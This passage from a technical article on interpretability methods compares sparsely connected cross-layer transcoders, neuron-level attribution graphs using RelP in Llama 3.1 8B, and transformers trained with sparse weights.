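| Tanh of the joined length | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Tanh of the summed lengths | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Separate tanh for each layer, then summed | 0.999 | 2.998 |

Once the tanh has saturated, summing the lengths inside it barely changes the penalty. Applying the tanh to each layer separately would penalize shortcuts heavily, but it would also remove the reason to merge the chain of Copenhagen features into one.

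Lange and colleagues also suggested letting each feature write only to a few nearby layers. In a model with 80 layers, a window of five would reduce the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to 390, so training would also take much less compute. Features could still skip steps within the window. They had not tested either idea when they proposed it.

### Limiting the links between features

The usual sparsity penalty limits how many features are active, but an active feature may still depend on thousands of earlier ones. A *sparsely connected* CLT also limits the number of connections between features. It multiplies the weight between each pair of features by a learned mask of 0 or 1. The mask is the same on every prompt, and a second penalty pushes most of its entries to 0. This should also remove the large weights between features that are never active together. Those weights make ordinary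 CLTs hard to interpret without a prompt.

A limit on links might discourage lookup tables as well. In the XOR model, the four features that recognise the true cases each read four inputs, so they need 16 links, while the original network's five neurons need only 12. With ten XORs, a lookup table would need 20,480 links and the two-step version would need 60. These counts are for a toy model, and a trained CLT might learn other shortcuts.

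One researcher built a sparsely connected CLT for Pythia-70M, a six-layer model, and added SAEs for the attention outputs. The attention weights came from the underlying model. Each training step ran the features twice, once with the underlying model's real activations and once with only the permitted links. The first run keeps the features close to the original computation, which training with the links alone might not do.

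The reconstruction error fell as the number of links rose, but it remained high even with every link allowed. One cause is that the run with limited links has no error nodes to correct it, so mistakes build up from layer to layer. Many features also died, as they did in ordinary dictionaries trained for comparison. With a median of about 100 links per feature, many features and links made sense, but the researcher doubted that they were more informative than the largest weights in ordinary dictionaries. He expected obvious gains only below about 20 links per feature.

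Feature splitting makes such a low number hard to reach. A feature that depends on whether the text mentions an animal needs only one link if there is an animal feature, but it may need hundreds if there are separate features for elephants, lizards, cats and other animals.

Memory is another obstacle. A CLT with as many features as ByteDance's has about 1.07 billion possible links between any two layers and 676 billion in total. Keeping only the 1,000 most promising links for each feature would reduce the total to about 1.2 billion, but any important link not among them would be lost.

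### Tracing the original neurons

Another way to avoid reconstruction error is to build the graph from the MLP's own neurons instead of a replacement model's features. An MLP's output is exactly the sum of its neurons' contributions, so the graph needs no error nodes. The usual objection is that too many neurons take part in any behaviour. Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons made neurons look worse than they are.

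Many of those comparisons treated the entries of the MLP's output vector as neurons. Using the neurons' own activations, before the layer combines them into its output, gave circuits about 100 times smaller. The method for ranking neurons also affects the results. Integrated gradients, a common choice, averages a neuron's effect over several steps between two prompts and can be noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues instead used RelP, which multiplies a neuron's activation by its gradient in a linear approximation of the model that holds attention weights and normalisation factors fixed, as an attribution graph does.

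RelP also needs a rule for the gated MLPs in recent models, where a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers. If these are 3 and 4, the activation is 12. Multiplying each number by its gradient gives 12 both times, for a total of 24. RelP halves both contributions so that they add up to 12.

The main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and harder sentences put another noun between the subject and verb. Each of the four sentence types had 300 pairs for choosing the neurons and 40 for testing them. Arora and colleagues kept the chosen neurons and set the rest to their average activations. With about 200 neurons kept, the model retained nearly all of its preference for the right verb. Setting those 200 to their average activations instead removed nearly all of that preference. At this size, the neurons did about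 as well as features from SAEs.

Starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections (edges) to keep over 80% of the preference. They acknowledge that even a reasonably thorough circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Dallas, Texas and Austin again

Arora and colleagues then took a question from the Claude 3.5 Haiku case studies, about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and wrote 50 questions of this kind for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For the Dallas question, their method found 257 important neurons, after they had excluded 12 by hand. They picked 23 of these with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups matched those that Anthropic's researchers had found with CLT features.

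They tested each group by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. Scaling any group except "state" could change the model's top answer. Changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions.

The neurons match single concepts less closely than their group names suggest. One of the two "Dallas" neurons mainly concerns Houston, and one "say Austin" neuron concerns words ending in "un". The researchers also picked the 23 neurons by their descriptions, so the diagram doesn't show how readable the other 234 are.

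Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons did much worse than transcoder features on automated interpretability tests. The results of Arora and colleagues seem to conflict with this finding because the two groups measured different things. Ameisen and colleagues measured how interpretable the most strongly activated neurons were, while Arora and colleagues took the neurons with the largest effects on one task and measured how few were enough for that task.

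Selecting neurons by activation can give different results from selecting them by effect. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 5 and each unit of activation changes the answer's score by 0.01, while another has an activation of 0.5 and each unit changes the score by 4. An activation threshold of 1 keeps only the first neuron, whose effect is 0.05 (5 × 0.01). Ranking by effect favors the second, whose effect is 2 (0.5 × 4).

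Neurons can therefore form small circuits and still be harder to label than transcoder features. Arora and colleagues point out that Ameisen and colleagues didn't report the simplest comparison, using the same tracing method on all neurons without a threshold. But Arora and colleagues' own main comparison was with SAEs, so it doesn't show that neurons match CLTs. Lindsey and colleagues describe neurons as a usable basis for attribution graphs, with some loss of sparsity, completeness or interpretability.

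### Training the whole model to be traceable

In 2025, researchers at OpenAI trained transformers in which most of the weights are zero. Each neuron in such a model reads from and writes to only a few entries of the residual stream, so a person can follow its connections. Since people trace the model itself, there is no replacement model that might compute its outputs differently.

Lin and colleagues worked with OpenAI on a public viewer for the MLPs in one of these models, a model that writes Python code. The viewer shows each neuron's inputs and outputs and the text that activates it. One neuron activates most positively on the keyword "for" and most negatively on the function "sorted". Sparse weights therefore don't guarantee one meaning per neuron. Lin and colleagues label the positive and negative activations separately, and they warn that the work has not been fully validated.

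Two other researchers, Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim, are trying to interpret the same model's weights one at a time. They set a weight to zero and look for the passages where the predictions change most. They aim to write a short program that correctly predicts when the weight matters.

Sparse weights reduce capability because a network with most of its weights fixed at zero can compute only some of what the same network could compute without this limit. At a given size, its best possible training loss is therefore no lower than a dense network's and usually higher, and closing the gap takes a larger network. The model in the viewer is also very narrow. Ordinary Python files contained so many words absent from its training data that Lin and colleagues had to simplify the files to get readable examples.

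Such a model also has to be trained from scratch, so studying it doesn't directly explain a model that people already use. Draye and colleagues' method avoids a new training run and keeps most of the original model's ability, but it makes only the attention sparse and leaves the MLPs as hard to interpret as before.
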